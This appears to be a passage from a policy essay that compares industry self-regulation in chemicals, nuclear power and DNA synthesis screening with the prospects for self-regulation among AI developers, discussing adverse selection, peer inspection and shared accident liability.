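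AI developers influence one another by hiring one another's staff, selling to the same customers and using the same suppliers. When the testing firm Irregular repaired its faulty tests, the repair reached four developers at once, much as a change in a country's food supply reaches people who never think about their diet. But a person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model may have none of these connections. A careless developer may also gain users whom careful ones refuse, whereas heavy drinkers gain nothing similar when other people drink less. The safety practices of developers near the frontier may therefore shift together to some extent, but there is little reason to expect the same of everyone who can release a dangerous model.

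### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell sharply. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, accidents and dealings with local communities. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The head of the Canadian association, quoted in Kernaghan Webb's *Voluntary Codes*, feared that if a paint company did something wrong, all chemical companies would be "tarred by the same brush".

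King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used the US government's public register of toxic emissions to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. A programme that attracted heavy polluters and then improved them would be spreading good practice as intended, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

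A later comparison of individual plants found no sign that the programme had reduced pollution. In several versions of the analysis, plants owned by participating companies raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution per unit of output by 7% to 9% compared with other plants. The average plant was cutting this measure by about 6% a year, so the difference was larger than a typical year's reduction.

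Incentives explain much of this. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that one company's failure often hurts the whole industry, which gives companies a reason to organise but also lets each rely on the others' efforts. Responsible Care at first had neither outside inspection nor a penalty for breaking the codes, so a polluting company could join, share the reputation that cleaner members had earned, and change very little. Companies with the worst reputations gain most from membership and so have the strongest reason to join, which economists call adverse selection. In 2003, Lenox and a colleague compared the codes of four trade associations and found that this problem did not affect a forestry programme that could expel members.

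Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found similar weaknesses in Australia and recommended a tripartite system, in which government and outside groups would share the job of regulation with the industry. The American association eventually moved some way in this direction. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it told critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify. Lenox told the same newspaper that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The industry's average therefore improved during these years, but the voluntary code doesn't seem to have been the reason.

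Low coverage was not the problem either, because in the late 1990s the association's members, who had committed to the codes, made about 90% of the country's basic chemicals. The laggards were among them. A long list of signatories to an AI safety commitment is similarly weak evidence of careful practice, particularly if companies that have recently embarrassed themselves are keen to sign.

### INPO and WANO in nuclear power

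The American nuclear industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO's inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit every plant and score it from 1 (best) to 4. The industry and INPO write the standards together, but INPO decides whether a plant meets them.

INPO had more ways to put pressure on a bad operator than Responsible Care did. Every year, it shows the chief executives a ranking of all plants from best to worst in a closed meeting, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. If a company doesn't respond, INPO goes to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of executives or the shutdown of a plant, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A plant's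 score also affects its insurance premiums. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and senior executives reviewed the organisation and decided to make it stronger.

Members accepted all this because an accident at one plant would harm all the others. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives this as the industry's motive for founding and supporting INPO. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the subject *Hostages of Each Other*. The danger was both political, since another meltdown might have closed the industry, and financial. Since a 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner has had to contribute to the costs of a major accident at any other reactor. Devanney, a harsh critic of the regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and says that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging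 to INPO.

Peer pressure still depended on government enforcement. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO sent a damning assessment to the company's board, and the top executives left. The threat that the NRC would keep a reactor shut made INPO's opinion very hard to ignore.

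How much INPO improved safety is uncertain. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, calls the industry's progress over 40 years "pretty remarkable" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), and gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants. Every American nuclear operator is a member, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which could explain some of the improvement. Inspection doesn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Just before, the plant had the best possible rating on all 17 of the regulator's performance indicators.

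The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) brought a similar approach to other countries after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It also sends peer teams to inspect plants, but its members include state-owned companies in many legal systems, and no common insurer or regulator backs its recommendations. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant belonged to WANO when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011, and WANO then decided to inspect plants more often. INPO's authority over careless operators therefore seems to depend on American institutions that are hard to reproduce internationally.

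The American oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. INPO's leaders described their methods to the presidential commission on the spill (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, wanted any such body to work alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission noted in its final report that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology, whereas nuclear operators mostly do not. AI companies are more like oil companies in this respect.

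### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. Researchers use it for medicines and vaccines, but someone could also use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. Careful suppliers check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Five companies set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to do this under a common protocol. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

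The remaining 20% matters a great deal because a buyer refused by a consortium member can order from a supplier outside it. This makes DNA synthesis a closer parallel to the misuse of AI models than chemicals or nuclear power. In 2006, before the consortium existed, a *Guardian* journalist bought a short piece of the smallpox genome, slightly altered to make it harmless, and had it delivered to a house in London. The supplier had not realised what it was selling.

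Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a much larger test in 2023, with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and disguised the orders with simple tricks, such as splitting the sequences up and adding harmless DNA. Thirty-six suppliers, including members of the consortium, sent the pieces. Signing up to screening evidently didn't guarantee that a company could detect a disguised order. Diffusion can supply better methods to companies that can't detect such orders, but companies that never screen need some other reason to start.

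Better screening methods have spread quickly through shared software. In 2025, scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs failed to recognise many of them. They had confidentially warned the programs' makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Suppliers that use those programs benefited without having to study the problem. Non-profit groups now also offer free screening software, which removes part of the cost that reluctant suppliers could cite as a reason not to screen. But suppliers still have to pay staff if they want to investigate suspicious orders. This cost becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, so suppliers that skip the work can undercut those that do it.

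Screening by 80% of suppliers would stop more buyers if a refusal had consequences. Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen perfectly and a buyer doesn't know which eight. A buyer who can try one supplier after another will eventually succeed. If every refusal leads to an investigation that stops the buyer, only the 20% of buyers who happen to choose a supplier that doesn't screen first will succeed, and each further supplier that starts screening cuts that share by ten percentage points. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen would still avoid being caught. The same reasoning would apply to AI companies that told one another about users they had banned for trying to make weapons, but not to downloaded models, because nobody would be there to report the request.

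The US government has tried to use its buying power to encourage screening. In 2010, it only asked suppliers to screen. In 2024, the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that did. A presidential order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. The government's AI plan of July 2025 again called for such a requirement, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Neither measure would directly bind a company that sells only to private buyers. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, and a US Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would also require screening by law.

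Even if rules covered every DNA supplier, laboratories could still buy machines that make short pieces of DNA and produce them themselves. These machines resemble open-weight models in that the maker may not see what customers do with them after the sale. The maker can build screening into the machine that would take some skill to remove, but developers of open-weight models don't yet have safeguards that are comparably hard to remove.

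### How AI compares with these industries

Companies started Responsible Care, INPO and DNA screening to protect their industry's reputation or prevent a disaster. Four features help explain why only INPO gained much power over its worst members.

| Feature | Chemicals | American nuclear power | DNA synthesis | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry barriers | High for large plants, but companies can operate outside the association | Very high, and every plant needs a licence | Moderate, and falling as machines get cheaper | Very high for training frontier models, very low for altering open-weight ones |
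| Visibility of bad practice | Emissions are public | Inspectors see it, and chief executives see the ranking | Hidden unless somebody places a test order | Outsiders can test released models but not internal practice |
| Sanctions | None in the original codes | Dearer insurance, pressure on boards, and a regulator that can close plants | Possible loss of government-funded customers | Some fines and lost contracts, none that reach anonymous modifiers |
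| Whether one failure harms everyone | Partly, through reputation | Yes, through public opinion and shared accident costs | Probably after an attack, but little before one | Partly, through public opinion and new laws |

Visibility wasn't enough in the chemical industry, where anyone could look up a factory's emissions but the trade association did not penalize members that lagged. AI safety ratings similarly make some careless companies visible without giving anyone the power to act on the result. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had a reason to punish a careless operator because they expected its accident to harm them too.

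Something like INPO is possible for frontier AI because there are few developers and they need a lot of money. But they don't share accident costs, and a rival's failure may bring them customers. Legislators could require them to share the costs. Suppose six frontier companies had to pay equal shares of the damage from an accident at any of them, and one had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $60 billion in damage. Halving that chance would save each of the other five an average of $5 million a year, which would give them a good reason to send inspectors. Membership would have to be compulsory, because otherwise the careful companies would leave to avoid paying for the careless one, or the careless one would never join.

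A pool of this kind would do nothing about someone who alters a downloaded model, just as INPO could not have policed home-built reactors. DNA synthesis is a better guide to that problem. After more than fifteen years of voluntary screening, providers representing most of the market had signed up, but a disguised order still got past almost all providers.
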